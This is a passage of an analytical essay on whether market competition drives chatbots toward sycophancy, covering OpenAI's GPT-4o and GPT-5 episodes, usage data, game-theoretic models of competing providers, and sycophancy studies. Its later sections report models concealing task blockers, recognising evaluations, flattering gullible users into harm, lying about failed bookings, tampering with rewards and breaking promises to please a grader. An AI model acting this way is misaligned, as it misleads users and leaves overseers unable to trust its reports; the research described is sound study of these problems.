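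Experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed that a model's warmth and sycophancy can vary separately. OpenAI said that the four optional personalities it launched with GPT-5, including a supportive "Listener" and a sarcastic "Cynic", all met its internal standard for low sycophancy. With GPT-5.1 it expanded the choice to eight styles and began testing separate controls for warmth, concision and emojis. A firm that offers such controls can keep its default fairly plain and still retain customers who want more affirmation.

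### The code red memo

Altman's "code red" memo of December 1, 2025 came after a different kind of threat, competition from Google. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier, with strong results in reasoning, mathematics and coding, and its Gemini app had grown to 650 million monthly users by October (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Altman told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising. Schechner and colleagues reported that OpenAI would pause its video generator, Sora, for eight weeks.

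As part of the response, Altman promised a new reasoning model that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own evaluations. But he also asked for better use of user signals and a top place on public leaderboards, the same kinds of measures that had favored flattery in GPT-4o. According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user signals and could now benefit from the increase in use.

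A firm that loses users to a more capable rival may therefore turn to the signals that reward agreeableness, even if its own restraint did not cause the loss. Competition can push firms toward flattery less directly than the third link describes, by making managers want higher satisfaction scores of any kind. There were already signs of this. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* relays a report that engagement metrics were taking priority in the last stage of training, and that the aim was to get people to log in every day. Some employees objected.

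### What the usage figures show

ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users early in 2026, although OpenAI's leaders had hoped for 1 billion by the end of 2025. The Information, a technology news site, reports that growth began to slow around the release of GPT-5, when users complained that the model was colder and had improved less than they expected. OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth had picked up in 2026 thanks to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were warmer and better at workplace tasks.

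Since both improvements arrived in the same releases, we can't tell from the recovery which one brought people back. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, model quality mattered more to users than flattery, which favors ability as the explanation, at least for practical tasks. A company that is raising money also has an incentive to blame a problem it has already fixed. BGR reports that in late 2025 OpenAI had instead told investors that time spent in the app slipped after it introduced content restrictions in August. These restrictions, which included parental controls and limits on what teenagers could discuss, may also have reduced use, but they are different from making the model's tone less agreeable.

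Outside data are mixed. *ChatGPT slowdown; maybe they should have deployed a Vibe Nano Banana?* (Grant), an analysis from the app-tracking firm Apptopia, found that time spent in the ChatGPT app fell sharply in the United States. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, by contrast, found a small rise over a longer period. ChatGPT's market share shrank, according to Apptopia figures reported in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026).

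| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per day, US users | 28 (July 30, 2025) | 20.5 (late October 2025) | Grant |
| Minutes per day, Gen Z | 31 (July 30, 2025) | 18 (late October 2025) | Grant |
| Minutes per day, ChatGPT app | about 16 (March 2025) | 17 (November 2025) | Epoch AI |
| Share of the chatbot app market | 69.1% (January 2025) | 45.3% (early 2026) | Nolan |
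| Weekly users | 700 million (August 2025) | 910 million (early 2026) | Platformer, The Information |

The timing doesn't fit the tone explanation well. American use peaked eight days before GPT-5 came out. Grant reports in *ChatGPT hits a soft patch* that the number of daily users worldwide leveled off only in early September, and that the steepest drop among users over 45 began around September 25. If people had left because GPT-5 sounded cold, use should have started falling in the second week of August, though some habits take longer to fade. Grant points to new rival products, such as Google's Nano Banana image editor, which took off from the end of August, and Meta's Vibes video feed. Epoch found a small rise between March and November, but comparing those two months would miss a summer peak, so the rise is compatible with the decline Grant describes.

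The loss of market share is larger, but the figures start seven months before GPT-5, so they include the months when GPT-4o was at its most flattering. ChatGPT's user numbers also rose while its share fell. It is also unclear whether people who moved to Gemini were choosing a more agreeable chatbot, because tests give conflicting results on how sycophantic Gemini is. The proportion of ChatGPT users who also used Perplexity doubled between July and October but stayed small. Perplexity is built around web search, so it is an unlikely choice for someone who misses a warm companion.

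Losses in 2026 had other causes too. OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business software, and it still had trouble keeping subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The number of subscribers still grew from 35 million in July 2025 to more than 50 million in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*. That growth spanned the whole backlash, and subscribers were among the loudest critics.

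### The retirement of GPT-4o

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. At ChatGPT's size, 0.1% of users could still be hundreds of thousands of people, enough for a loud protest.

The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it. Only paying users, about 5% of the total, had the option, so roughly 2% of them chose it on a given day. Even that share may understate its appeal, because it leaves out anyone who had already canceled and because people tend to stay with a product's default model. Still, on a given day about 98% of subscribers did not use the model whose removal had caused the revolt, although it was available in a menu.

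By January, users who chose the default over GPT-4o were choosing GPT-5.2 rather than the GPT-5 released in August. OpenAI (2026) explains that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth had "directly shaped" both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This resembles inheritance in the selection argument, since OpenAI dropped the old model after building some of what its fans liked into the new ones. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* notes that the company also retired GPT-5.1 on March 11, less than four months after releasing it. When models are replaced this quickly, a trait survives only if developers build it into later models.

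### How large the penalty was

If GPT-5's tone caused the whole gap between OpenAI's target and its actual number of weekly users, the penalty would be about a tenth of the users it had hoped for, or half the loss of a lone plain firm in the invented two-firm example. Tone probably caused much less of the gap, and possibly none of it, given the broken switcher, the new content restrictions, rival image tools and Gemini 3. ChatGPT's growth slowed, but it still gained about 200 million weekly users over the same months.

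OpenAI may know more than these figures show. It has said that cutting sycophancy can lower satisfaction, which suggests that it has seen this in its own tests. A firm can avoid the confounds of August 2025 by running an A/B test on two versions that differ only in how often they agree with the user. But a lower satisfaction score in such a test wouldn't show that anyone moved to a rival.

The managers' response is far better documented than the loss they were responding to. Within about a week of GPT-5's launch, Altman promised a warmer version, and the warmer default followed in November. This partly meets the test for a market that is robust in Critch's sense, since OpenAI made its model plainer and then retreated under pressure from worried managers. The retreat was incomplete because OpenAI restored warmth, but there is no sign that it deliberately restored the flattery it had cut by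 more than half. A firm may be able to restore the tone users miss without telling them that they are right.

### Choosing and sorting

OpenAI made its model plainer, then made it warmer within about three months, and announced both changes. The commercial-choice view describes this episode well. If market sorting alone were at work, OpenAI would have kept the plain style and slowly lost users to more agreeable rivals.

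But the managers did not choose every trait directly. Turley's memo set a target for daily users, and Altman's asked for more reliance on user signals and a high leaderboard rank. These goals don't specify how often a model should agree with people, so sorting among versions inside the firm can still determine that. The evidence for sorting between firms is weaker. Users clearly moved toward ChatGPT's rivals, but they may have done so for better image tools or stronger coding.

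## When competition corrects the fault

Competition probably helped push OpenAI back toward a warmer model after the GPT-5 backlash, but it can also push firms toward honesty. If a chatbot flatters people into bad decisions, rival firms have a chance to sell better advice. This argument has mathematical support. Under certain conditions, users do about as well as they would with a perfectly aligned model, even though no firm shares their aims.

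### Biases that cancel out

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who chooses treatments with help from AI models. Drug companies sponsor the models, which prefer effective treatments but also favor their sponsors' drugs, so the doctor can't fully trust any of them. But each drug has only one maker, so a bias toward one company's drugs works against all the others. If every company sponsors a model, the biases cancel, and the average of the companies' preferences matches the doctor's.

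The general version is a game between a user, Alice, and several providers. Alice must choose an action, and the best one depends on facts the providers know more about than she does. Each player has a utility function, which assigns a number to every combination of action and facts. Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, a fixed way of answering whatever Alice might write, much as a firm does when it trains and releases a model. Alice studies the rules, decides how to question the models, and acts on what she learns. Collina and colleagues analyze the game's Nash equilibria, in which no provider could gain by changing its rule while the others kept theirs.

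They assume that some mixture of the providers' utilities comes close to Alice's. Write *u* for Alice's utility, U₁ to Uₖ for the providers' utilities, *a* for the action and *y* for the facts. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every *a* and *y*

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here ε is the mixture's largest error. No single provider has to be close to Alice, and the condition becomes easier to meet as more varied providers enter the market.

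In every equilibrium, Alice's utility is then within 2ε of what she would get from a perfectly aligned model. This main result assumes that such a model could lead her to the best action given everything she and the providers know. Her choice then depends only on what she has learned, not on who told her.

If Alice did worse than that in an equilibrium, any provider could switch to the rule a perfectly aligned model would follow, and she would then do at least as well as with that model. Because the mixture tracks her utility, the weighted average of the providers' utilities would rise too, so at least one provider would gain by switching. Nobody can gain by switching in an equilibrium, so no such equilibrium exists. The error counts twice because the mixture can be off by ε both before and after the switch. Negative weights would break the argument, since one provider's loss could then raise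 the weighted average.

The result assumes that Alice knows how each model behaves, consults all of them, correctly judges how much each answer tells her, and knows what she wants. Collina and colleagues also prove versions with weaker assumptions. In one, she truthfully reports after each round how good every option looks to her, and at the end she is more likely to pick better options but doesn't always pick the best. In another, she tries every model and then uses only the one that serves her best, which resembles choosing a subscription.

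But even in that version, Alice chooses by user benefit, not by the satisfaction score. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called an approving chatbot objective, so people like them might test every model carefully and still subscribe to the one that flatters them. The providers' motives also differ from those of real firms. In the game, they care about what Alice does, such as which drug she prescribes, while a firm that depends on subscriptions cares at least as much about whether she comes back.

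### A bias that every firm shares

An invented example shows which biases competition can cancel. Suppose each of a user's decisions is scored from 0 to 1 on accuracy and on validation. Accuracy is how well the decision fits the facts, and validation is how much it lets the user feel in the right. Each player's utility is given by a pair of weights on (accuracy, validation). A user who only wants to decide well has weights (1, 0).

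One firm, at (1, 0.5), wants its users to feel vindicated because then they come back. A contrarian firm, at (1, −0.5), wants them to feel humbled. An equal mixture of the two is (1, 0), so the theorem applies with ε = 0. If a firm at (1, 0.8) replaces the contrarian, every mixture has a validation weight between 0.5 and 0.8, so none reaches 0.

Now suppose the user is at fault in a quarrel but doesn't know it, and will stand her ground unless a chatbot makes this clear. The table shows how much each player values the user's two options.

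| | Accuracy | Validation | User (1, 0) | Firm (1, 0.5) | Firm (1, −0.5) | Firm (1, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stands her ground | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| She apologizes | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gain if she learns the truth | | | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.5 |

When the flattering firm competes with the contrarian, the firms gain 0.3 on average if the user learns the truth, the same as she does. The contrarian gains 0.8 by telling her, so the two firms can't both stay silent for long. When the two flattering firms compete, both lose if she finds out, so neither has a reason to tell her.

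The best mixture of the two flattering firms is the firm at (1, 0.5) alone. Its utility exceeds the user's by between 0 and 0.5. Centering that range with the constant *c* makes ε 0.25. The theorem then guarantees only that the user gets within 0.5 of what an aligned model would give her, which is weak when accuracy runs from 0 to 1. When every firm's utility differs from the user's in the same direction, the guarantee depends on the firm that differs least. A firm at (1, 0.1) would improve it to within 0.1 however much the others flattered, if users tried that firm.

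Firms that share a bias can still tell the truth. If both flattering firms already did so, neither could keep the user ignorant by withholding the truth alone, because she would hear it from the other. The market therefore has a good equilibrium as well as a bad one, and the theorem doesn't determine which will occur.

For flattery, chatbots look closer to the uncovered case. All 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested leaned toward the user, with no clear trend since 2024. Some leaned less than others, but a user who wants no flattery needs a firm whose model has almost no lean or leans against the user.

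Collina and colleagues offer a reason for optimism about unintended errors. If every developer aims at the user's utility and errs in a random direction, the errors will fall on all sides of it, and some mixture of the models will come close. They tested this by having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, which stood in for a human, and under 100 rephrasings of it, which stood in for imperfect AI models. The best mixture of the rephrased versions matched the original judgments much better than any single version did. They found the same with movie ratings and with people's answers to opinion surveys. But rephrasing a prompt produces errors in many directions, whereas firms that all train on people's approval are likely to err in the same direction. Competition should do better against biases that differ from firm to firm, such as a preference for a sponsor's products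 or for the politics of the firm's founder.

Anyone can also ask a chatbot, for free, to argue against them and compare its answer with the friendlier one, but this helps only people who suspect they might be wrong.

### Personal models and public ones

Real firms serve millions of people who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to many users and compares two kinds of provider. One kind can commit to a separate conversation rule for each user, like a firm whose chatbot remembers past conversations. The other must use the same rule for everyone, like a firm that releases a model for anyone to download.

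This version assumes that each provider's utility splits into one part per user, and that each user's utility is close to a non-negative mixture of the providers' parts for that user. Under this condition, if models are personalized, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as they would with a perfectly aligned model that has the providers' combined knowledge. If models are anonymous, the same condition allows an equilibrium in which they tell users essentially nothing useful.

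Anonymous models can fail in this way because a provider that informs one user informs them all. Imagine a drug company whose model could help a thousand doctors but would also lead its largest customer to switch to a rival drug. If the company has to give everyone the same model, it may prefer a vague one. If it can tailor the model, it can compete for each of the thousand doctors separately, while its rivals compete for the large customer. Collina and colleagues restore the guarantee for anonymous models under further assumptions and a stronger condition, that some providers' utilities are themselves close to mixtures of their users' utilities. Even then, adding one user with unusual preferences can break the guarantee, whereas with personalized models the original users keep theirs.

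They also checked the conditions against survey data, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. The user-by-user condition held approximately, and the fit improved as they added providers, though some groups were harder to cover than others. Errors under the stronger condition were about 40% larger.

This finding seems to conflict with the worry that tailored chatbots will give the most flattery to the people who most want it. Both can be true if personalized competition gives users more of whatever they choose a model for, whether that is better decisions or the good feeling of being validated. If every firm gains by validating a particular user, personalization doesn't help her, because no mixture of the firms' interests matches her own.

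### Embarrassment

Outside the theory, firms also have reputations to protect. Willison called the flattery in GPT-4o's April 2025 update "a big story", and several journalists contacted him about it. In his favorite example, a Reddit user proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift. The model called the idea "genius" and, according to the post's title, recommended investing $30,000. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, despite its good test results.

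Reputation worked quickly in that case because the fault was ridiculous and a stranger could see it in a single screenshot. People also notice excessive praise more easily when it is for someone else's idea than for their own. A reply that calmly agrees with one side of a marital quarrel is harder to expose with a screenshot, since a reader would need the other spouse's account to know that anything was wrong with it. The version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, so in response to the embarrassment OpenAI removed the excess but left a good deal of ordinary flattery in place.

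### Selling frankness

In the two-feature example, one firm with little interest in validating users was enough to protect those who tried it. Anthropic presents Claude somewhat in this way. It wants Claude to resemble "a brilliant friend" who speaks frankly, and it has published measurements of how often Claude falls short.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, about 639,000. Roughly 38,000 (6%) were requests for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job or what to do about a partner. An automatic grader judged whether Claude pushed back where it should, held its position under challenge, kept praise proportional to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behavior in 9% of the guidance conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.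 Relationships accounted for 12% of the guidance conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones. Typical failures were agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, and reading romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because the user asked for it.

Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Users pushed back most in the subject where Claude was sycophantic most often, but the figures don't show how much of that sycophancy the pushback caused.

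Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial relationship scenarios in which users criticize Claude's first assessment or supply a lot of one-sided detail. During training, Claude wrote two answers to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for the model. Anthropic then tested the new model on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. The new model continued each conversation as if the earlier replies were its own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it was also sycophantic less often in other subjects.

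Users' reactions thus helped Anthropic find the fault, while the reward came from written principles. Anthropic couldn't tell how much the new scenarios contributed to the improvement, because Opus 4.7 differed from its predecessor in many ways and there was no version trained on everything except those scenarios. The size of the improvement is also uncertain because Claude models did the grading, although the researchers checked a small subset of the models' judgments by hand.

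Anthropic's study doesn't show whether franker answers win customers, because it has no figures on whether people rated the new answers lower or used Claude less. Anthropic gained on OpenAI mainly in coding and business software, where few people ask who was right in a personal dispute.

Customers also need to know which firm's model is franker. Anthropic's 9% can't be compared with the rate OpenAI published for GPT-5, because OpenAI used prompts designed to provoke flattery and Anthropic used real requests for guidance. Independent tests don't settle the question either, because they rank the same models differently. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it, such as a car repair that may have been unnecessary. Personal advice is often a credence good, and a firm that improves a credence good has trouble charging for the improvement.

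### Buyers who check the work

Businesses are better placed than individual users to judge a model's accuracy. A bank that uses a model to analyze company accounts will notice if the figures are wrong, and it has money at stake. The manager who signs the contract is usually not the person the model is flattering. AI companies that sell to businesses therefore have a reason to prefer accuracy to flattery.

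*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eight models resist pressure from users in financial work. The researchers work at Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. They asked the models questions with known answers and applied pressure in several ways. In some trials the user rejected the model's answer, whether or not it was right, and asked it to try again. In others the user also proposed a wrong answer. In a third group the model instead received invented information about the user's beliefs, preferences and past behavior that pointed away from the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that four of the models gave on FinanceBench, one of the question sets.

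| Model | No pressure | User rejects the answer | User proposes a wrong answer | User's profile favors a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 91 | 87 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89 | 83 | 69 | 55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 71 | 71 | 24 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 79 | 72 | 66 | 32 |

Open disagreement reduced most models' accuracy modestly, and by less than earlier studies had found outside finance. The slanted profiles reduced it far more. Adding neutral information instead left accuracy at 80% or above, so the slant, not the extra text, caused the drop. When a profile led a model to a wrong answer, the model usually didn't mention the profile's influence. On FinanceBench, the share of wrong answers without this acknowledgment ranged from 52% to 85% across the eight models. Having another model remove the slanted information first recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

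Zhao and colleagues wrote the profiles to contradict the right answer, so these failure rates are much higher than a bank would normally see, but the difference between the columns is still informative. An analyst who argues with a model can watch it change its answer and complain to the vendor, while one whose stored preferences biased the answer sees only a confident result that fits what they already thought. The difference fits a market in which vendors fix the failures customers can see, though the study doesn't show that complaints made the models less likely to give in when users openly disagree.

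### Faults that buyers cannot see

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, had a hidden fault. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they scored about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, has a section on this problem, "Blocker Deception".

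A report that doesn't mention a missing file pleases the customer more than an accurate one would, so the omission has the same commercial effect as flattery. It isn't sycophancy in the strict sense, because the model is describing its own work rather than validating the user, and there is no evidence that customers' preferences caused it.

Some invented numbers show when buyers would punish this. Two models each attempt 100 tasks, and each gets blocked on 10. The candid model reports all 10. The other reports 4 and presents the remaining 6 as finished, so at first it seems to have completed 96 tasks to the candid model's 90. Suppose that a reported failure costs the vendor 1 point of goodwill, that a concealed failure costs 3 points if the customer discovers it and nothing otherwise, and that customers discover a fraction *d* of concealed failures. The candid model costs its vendor 10 points,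 and the other costs

4 + 6 × 3 × d = 4 + 18d

The two are equal at *d* = 1/3, so the candid model does better in the market only if customers catch more than a third of the concealed failures. More generally, if a discovered concealment is penalized *m* times as heavily as an honest report, customers need to catch more than 1/*m* of the concealed failures. Severe penalties can therefore make up for poor detection, but only up to a point. Detection probably gets harder as models take on longer tasks, because checking a day's work takes far more time than checking a paragraph.

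Firms respond differently to faults that users notice. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that most user feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative and that the model often had trouble working out what people wanted. Altman had conceded at launch that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with", and said the company would prioritize it. A model that misreads instructions annoys its users immediately, whereas one that leaves a failure out of its report may not annoy them until months later, if ever.

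When users can't see a fault, its correction depends mostly on the firm's own tests. OpenAI found the omissions itself, published them, and added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce them. Two months earlier, according to a New York Times report relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company scrapped that model because it didn't meet safety standards, before customers had the chance to reject it. Fear of a later scandal may have played a part, but competition alone could as easily have favored an early release.

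A firm's tests can also miss what a model leaves out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing evaluations, and expects test results to become more misleading over time. If a model reports obstacles faithfully whenever it recognizes a test, its developer will overlook the same omissions as its customers.

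## Does selection produce agreeable answers or a drive for approval?

Competition could make every chatbot more agreeable without making any of them seek approval. A model with a fixed agreeable style would praise everyone's work in much the same way. A model with a cue-dependent habit would praise work when the user seems to hope for praise. An approval-seeking model would praise work when it expects whoever rates the answer to like praise.

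All three behave alike when a user hopes for praise and then rates the answer. They behave differently when the user and the evaluator want different things. Suppose a user shares a short story and a separate evaluator scores the chatbot's reply.

| | User hopes for praise, evaluator rewards praise | User hopes for praise, evaluator rewards criticism | User asks for criticism, evaluator rewards praise | User asks for criticism, evaluator rewards criticism |
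|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed style | Praise | Praise | Praise | Praise |
| Cue-dependent habit | Praise | Praise | Criticism | Criticism |
| Approval-seeking | Praise | Criticism | Praise | Criticism |

In ordinary chats the evaluator is usually the user, so the cases in the two middle columns are rare, although some people do ask for harsh criticism and then click thumbs-down when they get it. A habit and a drive for approval also differ in how fast the behavior changes. A habit reflects what earned high ratings in the past, so it persists until further training alters it. An approval-seeking model will adjust its answers as soon as it learns that the evaluator's taste has changed.

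A fixed style can't explain all the sycophancy in current models. Sharma and colleagues found that chatbots commented more warmly on the same text when the user claimed to have written it, so at least some of the behavior depends on cues. It is unclear whether any of it is approval-seeking. One model can also have both agreeable habits and a drive for approval. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suggests describing a model as a collection of computations that are activated by particular contexts and gain or lose influence through selection. Under that description, a model could flatter by habit in conversation and reason about its grader when it writes code.

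### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) come closest to simulating a market. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

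For each training item, El and Zou had a model write competing messages. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different biographies, who each wrote down their thoughts and picked the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trained it only on the message the majority chose. Text feedback also trained it to predict what each audience member had thought.

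After training, each model competed against its untrained version before a simulated audience. The table shows by how many percentage points the trained model's win rate exceeded 50%.

| Task | Model | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.08 | +0.52 |
| Sales | Llama | +6.26 | +5.93 |
| Elections | Qwen | +2.41 | +3.04 |
| Elections | Llama | +4.16 | +4.87 |
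| Social media | Qwen | +5.44 | +7.51 |
| Social media | Llama | +2.82 | +2.43 |

El and Zou also had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. The next table gives the percentage it flagged, averaged over three runs.

| Harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
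| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| Populism (elections) | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Disinformation (elections) | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior (social media) | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior (social media) | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
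| Disinformation (social media) | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Harm rose in nine of the ten rows, although the models were told to stay truthful. The exception is Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by 15% with rejection fine-tuning and 29% with text feedback while the model won more contests. Llama still produced more disinformation after training than Qwen did.

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The most striking figure in the paper, a 188.6% rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, is a rise from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. Rejection fine-tuning increased Qwen's misrepresentation in sales by 57%, or about five more misleading pitches per thousand. Its win rate hardly changed, so in that case the added misrepresentation did not come with competitive success.

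The abstract also pairs gains and harms from different models or training methods. For elections, it reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism. The gain came from Llama with text feedback, while the increases in disinformation and populism came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. Llama with text feedback produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism. For sales, the abstract pairs Llama's 6.3-point gain from rejection fine-tuning with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's misrepresentation rose 5.7%. The social media figures all come from Qwen with text feedback.

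El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred pitches from Llama trained with text feedback to pitches from the untrained model in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Simulated customers preferred them 55.9% of the time, so they were a good guide to which pitch people would pick, at least for this model and task. The check didn't measure how buyers would have felt when the product arrived.

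The experiment is good evidence that selecting the messages an audience chooses can raise the rate of false or inflammatory claims. It is weaker evidence about competition between firms, because the competing messages in training came from the same model and no rival firm adapted or lost customers.

El and Zou's experiment also provides little evidence about motives. The trained models saw the product, candidate or news story they were writing about but nothing about the person who would judge the message, so they couldn't tailor it to individual tastes. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the model praised the "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it called the case silicone, which the product description never did. A habit of adding concrete, appealing details would explain this. Text feedback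 comes closer to teaching a model to understand its evaluator, and on average it raised win rates slightly more than rejection fine-tuning. But El and Zou did not test whether the model used its predictions about the audience when it wrote.

### Learning which users to flatter

Unlike that audience, real users reveal a lot about themselves to a chatbot. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model does with such information in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model played a therapist. Some users, whom the researchers called "gameable", rewarded it for endorsing urges such as drug use, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Unlike the others, the gameable users had background descriptions that made them seem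 gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and to advise the others properly. The result held when the descriptions did not call the gameable users gullible. Standard sycophancy tests missed the change, and with 2% gameable users the trained model scored no differently from the original. Averages such as Conlon and Schwardmann's could miss it too.

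A model has fewer opportunities of this kind when paid raters score it. Williams and colleagues point out that it usually has no information about the rater, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Training on user signals removes that protection, especially if a chatbot remembers past conversations.

In another setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had a second model discard harmful conversations before each round of training. The lies stopped, but the model began steering users away from booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

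Training alone could produce this result, which looks like a model outwitting its supervisor. Over several rounds of random sampling, training can find whatever a new supervisor lets through, even if no version of the model represents the supervisor. Establishing approval-seeking would require seeing a single trained model adapt to a new evaluator without more training.

Williams and colleagues also let the therapist model reason in writing before it answered. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and rarely wrote down an openly harmful motive. They call this motivated reasoning and warn that such text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The written reasoning is therefore poor evidence for or against approval-seeking.

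These were small models with simulated users. In the best-known case with real users, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, people complained about flattery that was general and easy to spot.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) studied whether a model trained to flatter might progress to the more serious problem of reward tampering, meaning interference with the process that assigns its reward. According to Williams and colleagues, the study used a carefully designed sequence of training tasks and found tampering only in very rare cases. So flattery can lead to tampering, but the experiment gives little reason to expect this from ordinary training on user ratings. The stronger evidence that models pursue their graders' approval comes from training in which flattery played no obvious part.

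### Setting the grader against the user

Højmark and colleagues, at the AI safety organization Apollo Research and at OpenAI, ran their test of reward-seeking on four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in the same training run. None had been through safety training.

They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. One copy's documents might say that OpenAI's automatic grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then wrote code. The documents described only what graders and users liked, not how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't imitate a model described in the text.

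A capable model might disbelieve preferences stated in the prompt or suspect a test, although stating them there would have been easier. Højmark and colleagues also needed the user's preference to oppose the grader's, because a model told only about its grader might infer that users want the same thing and follow the grader in order to serve them. In an early version that described only one party's preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders made a similar inference. It read that European Union law favored list comprehensions, concluded that the leaders would want to comply, and switched to list comprehensions.

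Højmark and colleagues measured how far a model sides with the grader by the gap

Δ = logit R(grader prefers the feature, users oppose it) − logit R(users prefer the feature, grader opposes it)

R is how often the feature appears in the model's code, and logit R is ln(R / (1 − R)), the logarithm of the odds. A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the users.

Across 14 coding tasks, this gap grew during training, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. The later versions had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just better at absorbing documents.

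The researchers then tested more serious conflicts. In one task the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. After documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, a late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. After documents said the reverse, it did so 9% of the time. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Believing that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the late version's odds of breaking its promise by about 68, and the early version's by about 2. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify a regulatory report, produced a similar pattern.

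The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it mostly honest. Its honesty depended on what it thought would score well, as an approval-seeking model's would.

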